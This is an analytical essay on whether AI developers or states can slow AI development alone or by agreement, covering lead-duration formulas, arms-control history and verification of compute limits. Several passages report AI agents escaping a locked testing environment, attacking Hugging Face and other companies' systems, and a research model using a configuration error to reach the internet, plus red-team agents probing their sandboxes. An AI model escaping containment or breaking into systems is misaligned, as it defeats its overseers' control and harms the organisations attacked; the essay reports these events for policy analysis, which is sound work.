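Race models show that a careful competitor risks losing its lead, but they don't show how long it can be careful before that happens. This depends on the size of the lead, how much the leader slows down, and how much its rivals' progress depends on the leader's.

### What counts as a slowdown

In a unilateral slowdown, one party deliberately develops AI more slowly without a matching promise from its rivals. A halt is the extreme case. A delayed release is different, because the developer can still use the finished model to build the next one while keeping it from customers. Moving staff from capability to safety work slows development only if the remaining staff can't keep up the old pace, which is less certain now that AI systems do part of the work.

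When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but does not prevent accidents inside the company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a locked testing environment. A later release date would not have stopped them.

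Delaying a release can still reduce a developer's lead over its competitors. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and drops to a fraction *f* of its former pace, while the follower keeps its own. Each month the follower makes one month of progress and the leader makes *f* months, so the lead shrinks by 1 − *f* and lasts

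*L* / (1 − *f*) months.

A six-month lead at half pace therefore lasts 12 months. It lasts longer if the follower has been copying the leader. Let *k* be the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying, and suppose that this part slows down along with the leader. The follower's pace falls to (1 − *k*) + *kf*, and the lead lasts

*L* / ((1 − *k*)(1 − *f*)) months.

The table shows how many months a six-month lead lasts.

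| Leader's pace | Follower copies nothing | Half of the follower's progress is copying |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 24 | 48 |
| Half | 12 | 24 |
| A quarter | 8 | 16 |
| Zero (a halt) | 6 | 12 |

A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer but does not allow more total delay. A leader at half pace uses up a six-month lead in 12 months and ends up six months behind where it would have been. A leader that halts loses the same six months in six months. The total delay possible before the follower catches up is *L*/(1 − *k*), however the leader spreads it out.

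In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By slowing down alone, a country with a six-month lead could gain a year only if half of its rival's progress came from copying, and two years only if three-quarters did. A country with a 12-month lead could gain a year even if its rival copied nothing. In each case, its lead would be gone by the end.

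These formulas simplify a good deal. A follower copies what the leader has already done, so it has less to copy as it gets closer. Suppose copying is proportional to the remaining gap and initially accounts for half of the follower's progress. If the leader drops to half pace, a six-month lead shrinks to 3.6 months after half a year, 2.2 after a year and 0.8 after two years. The simpler formula gives 4.5, 3 and 0 months. When copying declines with the gap, the leader loses more of its lead early on but then keeps a small one, because a follower with little left to copy can only match the leader's reduced pace.

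The size of the lead also depends on the capability. If the United States slowed to half pace and China didn't copy its advances, the American lead of about six months over GLM-5.2 would last a year, but the four-month lead on cyber tasks would last eight months. The formulas assume that the follower doesn't speed up when the leader slows down, and nobody has a good estimate of *k*.

If the leader could stop all the copying, a follower that had relied on it for half its progress would slow to half its pace. The leader could then also slow to half pace indefinitely without its lead shrinking. This is probably why Amodei combines his call for a slowdown with measures against China. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he supports limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised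 distillation.

### Reasons to slow down alone

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made an early case for restraint in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". She objected that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing down as hopeless without examining it. An arms race rewards the winner, but she argued that nobody gains by being first if advanced AI is likely to destroy its builders along with everyone else. She also thought the evidence that had persuaded her could persuade others, including people in rival companies and countries.

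Grace is right that a party should not hurry towards something it expects to be a disaster. But if its rival builds the same thing a few months later, its restraint only postpones the disaster. Slowing down alone therefore has to achieve something more, such as slowing the rival too, giving somebody time to make the technology safer, or giving the rival time to change its mind.

Followers slow down somewhat when leaders do, because they have less to copy. They may also feel less threatened, although a company that builds AI because customers want it has no reason to stop.

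Extra time is useful only if researchers know what to do with it. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone, and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" by comparison. That is plausible, but it also means a company needs models near the frontier to do this research, and so has a reason not to fall far behind.

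Another argument is that safety failures first hurt the party that is racing. In 2026 this was only partly true. OpenAI had to stop training and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But the agents had broken into other companies' systems as well as OpenAI's own. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models. A developer that bears only part of the damage will be less careful than one that bears all of it. A state has more reason to be careful than a company, because more of the victims are its own citizens.

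A company may also persuade others by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. When Anthropic promised in September to admit independent evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. However, admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model, so rivals may not copy a delay as readily.

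### Reasons not to

The obvious objection to slowing down alone is that it means losing a lead. This objection is stronger for a company than for a country, because American companies are closer to one another than they are to China's. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a two-month lead drops to half pace, a rival still at full pace catches up in four months, even without copying anything.

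A slowdown may also delay progress by less than its length suggests. If a company stops training but keeps buying chips, it can train a much larger model as soon as it resumes. If its stock of chips grew as fast as the world's AI computing power, it would have about 15% more chips after a six-week halt and more than three times as many after a year. In the meantime, it could use the chips to serve customers, then switch them back to training. To prevent a sudden jump, the company would have to limit the size of its next training run as well as postpone it.

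The remaining objection is that restraint puts less trustworthy developers in front, but whether it does depends on who is next. If Anthropic slows down, OpenAI and Google benefit first, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of whether they are less careful. The objection also assumes that the follower's carefulness is fixed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that commits to safety can lose and still reduce the chance of disaster, because the follower no longer has to cut as many corners to win. This would not reassure a government that worries more about its rival's intentions than about its mistakes.

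Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a complete halt. Authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. Only the first reason concerns rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether he would want a halt if every relevant party joined it. If he wouldn't, rivals are not what prevents him from stopping.

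### Technologies that states gave up

In "Paths Untaken" (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected cases of states and scientists holding back from a technology. He argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is, partly because a technology that nobody built is easy to forget. His cases show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works against a determined rival, which would require looking at what the rivals did.

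The United States joined the race to build a supersonic airliner in June 1963, when John F. Kennedy announced a programme just after Pan Am had taken options on the British and French Concorde. Boeing won the contract, but costs rose and people objected to the noise. Congress ended funding in March 1971, although Concorde and its Soviet counterpart were already flying. Neither rival stopped in response. Concorde entered service in 1976, but only the British and French national airlines flew it commercially, with 14 aircraft between them, while Boeing sold its slower 747 worldwide. The United States could stop alone because few airlines wanted supersonic aircraft, so its rivals lost money by continuing and did the Americans little harm.

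Weak demand also explains much of Richard Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up biological weapons. His advisers thought the weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its programme. Although the United States no longer had a biological arsenal, its nuclear forces still deterred an attack.

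Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops did it clearer economic harm. Europe kept control over the rules for what its farmers grew, but lost part of an industry. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, while American farmers planted them on most of their soybean fields. Demand was weak in Europe because shoppers distrusted the crops, but European livestock farmers kept importing modified soybeans as feed. In 2012 the German company BASF announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

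In all these cases, the party that held back either didn't much want the technology or had something else that did the same job. Governments and investors want AI much more than airlines wanted supersonic jets. Greater perceived risk could reduce that demand, as it helped to do with the jets, but there is little historical evidence that a state will give up something it considers decisive while a close rival continues to build it.

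### The letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the statement had 1,224 signatures the day after publication, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. By mid-September it had nearly 1,400 signatures.

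Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits independent evaluators, with access like an employee's, who check that it keeps its safety commitments.
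2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this let others watch the company but did not slow it down, and that any measure that would slow it down depended on somebody else. The criticism was fair at the time. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought that OpenAI and Anthropic each saw a prisoner's dilemma and wanted some assurance about the other before slowing down. Both were also preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell that week.

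### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of what the companies did next was a slowdown, and some was only a delayed release.

| Company | What it stopped | When | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Short halt |
| OpenAI | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Delayed release |
| Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next generation of models | November to January at the earliest | Slowdown |
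| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Delayed release |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days after training | Slowdown |

OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, and paused again in September because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the second pause, it moved its training environments offline and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Outside reviewers who had found other weaknesses in its systems had not verified the fixes.

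This eleven-day pause is a poor test of whether one party can slow down alone, because a company would probably stop to repair faulty equipment even in the middle of a race. The pause was also too short to affect a lead much.

Anthropic's delay is a better test, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, by at least six weeks to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of capability research. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to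 focus on safety work*.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". If all of Anthropic's progress stopped for that long, it would lose nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. The actual loss is smaller because other work continued. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even with a complete six-week stop, its progress over the year would still be about 1.8 times as fast as before.

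Nobody outside Anthropic can check those plans. Tech Trenches, a blog, points out that the company is the only source for both the old and new dates and will decide for itself when the safety work is good enough. But Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned in October a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. Products for sale were less affected, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

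The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it weakens the claim that the stock market makes any slowdown impossible.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's halt, and Google released four Gemini 4 models over the autumn. Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He credited the faster pace of releases partly to AI systems that help build their successors (Mathur, 2026; The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Amodei wants to limit that process, and the interview appeared the day before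 his announcement.

Companies had planned these releases long before the pauses, so the releases don't show that anyone sped up to exploit one. There is also no sign that other companies slowed down because a competitor had paused. The pauses were too short, and Anthropic's was too recent, to show whether followers progress more slowly when a leader holds back for a year.

### Washington and Beijing reply

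Both governments rejected Amodei's September proposal within days. Donald Trump said the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

Trump argued that a slowdown would let China catch up quickly. That would be true of a long halt, but if the United States slowed to three-quarters pace and China kept its present pace, a six-month lead would last two years. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind to exploit a slowdown, and thezvi also believes the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows. Their view depends on China not speeding up and on the lead being about as large in the areas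 that matter most for security as it is overall.

Beijing had its own reasons to object. Amodei asked China to cooperate while urging Washington to deny it advanced chips and stop its companies from copying American models. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Measures that extend the American lead would let Washington slow down without losing it, but they also make the slowdown look to Beijing like a plan to hold China back. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, made that accusation.

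In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) expect that China's position could change if its companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The two governments agreed later in September to talk about AI. Trump still opposed broad restrictions in late November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress.

### What firms can do and what states can do

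A company can postpone training, withhold its models and move its staff without anyone's permission, but it can't make its competitors do the same. If several companies agree to slow down, they may break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade.

The US has applied antitrust law to this kind of agreement before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the country's main carmakers for agreeing to slow the development of pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that the ban protected public safety. Companies may lobby for a law together, and each may slow down on its own, but a joint schedule for training models would be legally risky. Infobae reports that Amodei therefore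 wants the government to grant an exemption. Leicht and Singer write that the president could instead use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

Companies would also have to agree on what to limit. On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers had better ways to monitor AI, and Altman endorsed the idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not say what the first limit would be.

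Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their error per piece. Suppose two models each have a total error of 700 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,250, their errors per piece are 0.70 and 0.56. The second model would seem much closer to a limit, though it predicts the passage no better. Measuring error per letter would solve this particular problem.

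A voluntary limit also fails if a capable company stays outside it. Leicht and Singer warn that if a single major developer defects, almost as much risk would remain as before. The risk of an accident depends most on the least careful developer, whose advantage grows as the others slow down.

A government can deal with this at home by imposing the same rule on every company. The country then risks only its lead over foreign rivals, which is larger than any company's lead over its domestic competitors. Amodei has proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build a more powerful one. If a new generation takes six months and all capability work stopped during the wait, development would slow to between two-thirds and three-quarters of its former pace. China would then close a six-month lead in 18 months to two years, even if it copied nothing.

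## Whether rivals can agree to slow down

A national law binds all developers within a country, but not those abroad. To slow down for longer than its lead lasts, the United States would need a coordinated slowdown, in which it and China each reduce their pace on condition that the other does too. No court could enforce such an agreement, so each government would keep to it only while it expected to lose more than it gained by cheating.

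### How repetition makes restraint possible

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each side goes fast whatever the other does. But governments deal with each other for years, and each can answer cheating by going back to racing. Suppose a state earns *R* per period when both hold back, *P* when both race, and *T* when it races secretly while its rival holds back. A cheat earns *T* for *k* periods, until its rival has noticed and responded, and *P* from then on. The discount factor *d* is the value a state puts on a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. Cheating is then worth an average of (1 − *d*ᵏ)*T* + *d*ᵏ*P* per period, with later periods counting for less. Restraint is worth *R*, so cheating doesn't pay if

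*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right side is 0.5. If the rival responds after one period, *d* must be at least 0.5. If the rival takes four periods, *d* must be at least about 0.84, because 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5. Slow detection therefore rules out agreements that less patient governments could otherwise keep.

A state may have a low *d* because it is impatient or because the race may soon be over, after which nobody can punish it. The table assumes perfectly patient governments and shows how quickly each would have to catch the other cheating.

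| Chance each month that the race ends for good | Longest delay before a response that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 2% | 34 months |
| 5% | 13 months |
| 10% | 6 months |
| 20% | 3 months |

The calculation so far assumes that cheating doesn't affect when the race ends. But a government that cheats may win the race before its rival can respond. Let *w* be the chance of this, and suppose the winner goes on earning 5 per period. The condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5/(1 − *w*). When *w* is 25% and *k* is 4, *d* must be at least 0.90. When *w* is 50%, the right side reaches 1 and no government is patient enough to meet the condition. If the winner earned 9 per period instead, no government would be patient enough even when *w* is 25%.

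### Why states refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom limit their weapons because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. Often no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because without this risk, a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go anywhere.

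In their model, a state that tries to arm secretly succeeds in any given period with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out discounting, an agreement deters cheating if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *c*,

where *S* is what the two sides save by not arming or fighting, *G* is the gain from arming successfully, and *c* is the cost of trying. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *c* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, the rival needs a 33% chance of detecting it. If the effort has a 20% chance of success, the rival needs an 88% chance. The faster a state could break out of an agreement, the more its rival has to see.

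The model implies that the two sides could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether each was complying, even about a weapon that one of them could build quickly and that would decide a war. With perfect monitoring, each side would learn at once if the other cheated, and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. The prospect of a decisive weapon therefore prevents an agreement only when monitoring is slow or incomplete.

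Iraq shows the problem with inspections that reveal more than whether a state is complying. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but searching them would also have revealed how his guards protected him, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

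American and Soviet negotiators dealt with this problem in the 1980s. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. For the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

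These cases fit the theory well, although Coe and Vaynman had less access to Soviet deliberations than to American ones. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the inspection problem caused.

### Three attempts at restraint

| | Washington Naval Treaty | Nuclear test moratorium | Biological Weapons Convention |
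|---|---|---|---|
| **Main parties** | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Originally the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, later most states |
| **What it limited** | Size, guns and total tonnage of the largest warships | All nuclear tests | Developing, making and keeping biological weapons |
| **How states checked** | Spies and newspapers | Seismic stations and air samples | Intelligence, with a right to complain to the UN Security Council |
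| **How long it lasted** | 1922 to 1936 | November 1958 to September 1961 | In force since 1975 |

The Washington treaty capped each new battleship at 35,000 tons and set the ratio of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at 5:5:3. It needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards. According to Coe and Vaynman, the British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss ships slightly over the limit but thought small excesses hardly mattered. The same governments failed to limit aircraft or armies. An aircraft factory could switch from civilian to military production, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

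Naval rivalry then shifted to cruisers. The treaty limited their size, but only a further treaty in 1930 limited their number. The limits on battleships ended because Japan, which had come to resent its lower ratio, gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 and was free to build from 1937. Good monitoring couldn't keep Japan in the treaty, but the notice period gave the others time to prepare.

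The test moratorium was more like the pauses that AI companies have announced. The three governments stopped testing voluntarily while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. The talks stalled over underground explosions, which seismologists couldn't always tell from earthquakes. By 1961 the United States wanted at least a dozen inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

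The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and carried out more than 50 tests in little over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had evidently prepared while the pause was still in effect. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union gained because it was readier to start again, not because its tests went undetected. An AI developer that stops training but keeps buying chips and preparing data would have the same advantage.

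In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They reached an agreement by leaving out underground tests, which they couldn't check, so the arms race continued through underground testing.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the extent of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain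 in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The convention had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik defected. With the payoffs used above, a 14-year delay would deter only a government that valued next year at least 95% as much as this one. The treaty has survived partly because most of its members never wanted such weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, saying it would endanger national security and confidential business information. This is the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe. Biological research resembles AI more closely than battleships do, because the same laboratory can serve peaceful and military aims, and a small one may be enough.

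### Tacit restraint and negotiation

In "Arms Races and Cooperation" (1985), George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson compared ways out of arms races. In tacit bargaining, a state holds back some of its own arming and waits for its rival to do the same, as the nuclear powers did in 1958. This needs no treaty, but each side has to judge correctly what the other is doing. Suppose two states are both holding back, and each has a 5% chance per month of mistaking the other's restraint for cheating. The chance that neither makes this mistake in ten months is 36%. If each responds to apparent cheating by racing, the restraint will probably collapse within a year even though neither state cheated.

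Negotiators can reduce such mistakes by defining a violation and arranging to check for it. But talks take time, and a government may build something just to have a concession to offer. Neither method works if one state would rather race than see both sides hold back. Political scientists call this deadlock, and in the formula it means that *P* is greater than *R* for that state.

Companies that slow down in the hope that others will follow are bargaining tacitly. Their rivals can see when a model comes out but not when its training began, so misjudgments are likely.

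### Whether data centres are easier to inspect than missiles

A large AI data centre is much easier to find than a mobile missile because it stays in one place, takes months or years to build and draws a great deal of power. Private companies own most of the American ones, and an inspector is less likely to come across military secrets in a commercial data centre than at a missile base. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Data centre locations seem no more sensitive than those.

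Inspectors would have to examine the software and the data, because a building full of chips looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Unlike a missile inspector who sees a warhead, someone who copied a model's weights would have the capability itself. Monitoring equipment could also give a rival's hackers a way in. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for states that conceal more about their economies and governments, which would give China additional reasons for concern.

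Data centres therefore ease the trade-off for some limits and worsen it for others. Two governments could check a cap on the number of chips or the size of data centres without learning much about any model, but checking a rule about which models a developer may train would require far more access. However, a cap would also restrict hospitals and banks that use the same chips. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma with dual-use technologies, since states want to end costly military competition but keep valuable civilian uses.

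### What governments could check

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, reviewed the options in a working paper that has not gone through peer review. They consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Governments would have to answer four questions about it:

1. Did a developer train and use its models in the way it declared?
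2. Do the declared models and data comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do any large-scale work that nobody declared?
4. Are there hidden data centres?

A country that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least able to detect it, so excellent tests of declared models would be of little use if the country could hide a second data centre.

To check whether a developer trained a model as declared, inspectors could ask it to save copies of the model at intervals. They would then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training on a small group of chips that both sides trust, and compare the results. If a developer had falsified 5 of 100 stretches and inspectors repeated 20, they would have a 68% chance of picking at least one of the false stretches. But a false stretch might still pass the comparison, because nobody yet has good tests for code and data that a developer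 has designed to pass it.

Power meters could help inspectors detect undeclared work. Inspectors would estimate how much computing a data centre had done from the electricity it used, then check whether the declared training and customer services accounted for it all. This could show them that some work was undeclared, but not what that work was. To learn more, they could attach devices that copy the data passing between chips, then compare that data with the declared work.

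The table combines the assessment by Baker and colleagues with other evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Object of the check | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power supply, site visits | Usable now |
| Chip locations | Sales records, a register of owners, random inspections | Possible now for new chips, weak for smuggled ones |
| A company's safety practices | Embedded evaluators | Possible now within a country |
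| Hidden projects | Whistleblowers, staff interviews, intelligence agencies | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Total computing in a data centre | Power meters and other sensors | Needs research and new equipment |
| Content of a training run | Repeated training, devices on the links between chips | Needs research and trials against determined cheats |
| Content of a training run, recorded by the chip itself | Security features inside the chip | Probably years away in secure form |

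Chips already have some of the necessary features. One is confidential computing, which lets one party run a test on another's model without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be vulnerable to hacking, and each government would have to trust chips that its rival's companies had designed or made. Once a secure version existed, manufacturers would still have to adopt it, and data centres might have to replace their older chips. Devices outside the chip would be quicker to introduce, because technicians could add some of them to existing data centres.

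Smuggling shows how poorly governments now track chips. About 9,500 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in ten months, assuming each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is less than 2% of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The 9,500 chips would draw roughly 13 megawatts including cooling, no more than many factories use.

Leicht and Singer explain that an embedded evaluator has access to a company's models, logs and internal messages. That access could show quite soon whether Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping promises to each other. The United States and China would find this arrangement the hardest to accept, because a rival's evaluator inside a frontier company would be ideally placed to spy. Evaluators from an institution that both governments trusted would be safer, if such an institution existed, but they would still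 see only the companies that let them in.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They accept that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections and other access can often take their place. This is technically true, but states have refused such access when it threatened their security, so the missing tools matter most between enemies. In September 2026, Singer still described the science of verification as "nascent".

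### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Even a limit on computing that governments can check loses its effect as developers learn to do more with the same chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies the central estimate to a model that at first needs 10²⁶ operations.

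| Years after the limit begins | Operations needed for the same performance | H100s needed for a ten-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 9,500 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3,400 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 150 |

After four years, a developer could match the original model with half the computing DeepSeek used for V3, on a group of chips too small for the methods Baker and colleagues review. Better chips would shorten the time further. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit by almost two-thirds every year, and inspectors would have to check ever smaller data centres.

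A slowdown would reduce this effect somewhat if it also restricted experiments, because researchers use a lot of computing to find better algorithms. Baker and colleagues mention this possibility, along with limits on chip production, but consider it costly. They doubt that any agreement could withhold a capability permanently. They think inspectors should watch the frontier so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before others can reproduce them. By that standard, a limit that works for two years could be well worth having, though governments would need a plan for using that time.

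### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, and on 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", where the Chinese statement has "AI" and "in November 2026".

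Neither statement limits what either country may develop. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

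Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had prepared the channel in talks with Chinese officials, gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said a summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they would keep competing.

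On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough followed, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

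Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The second phrase covers far less, since an army makes thousands of minor decisions a day. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the White House put in writing.

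TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. Monitoring would be very hard, because to check whether a person had really approved an attack, an inspector would need to see the other side's command system in operation, which no army would allow. The understanding may still influence how commanders write their own rules, but neither side could rely on it in a war.

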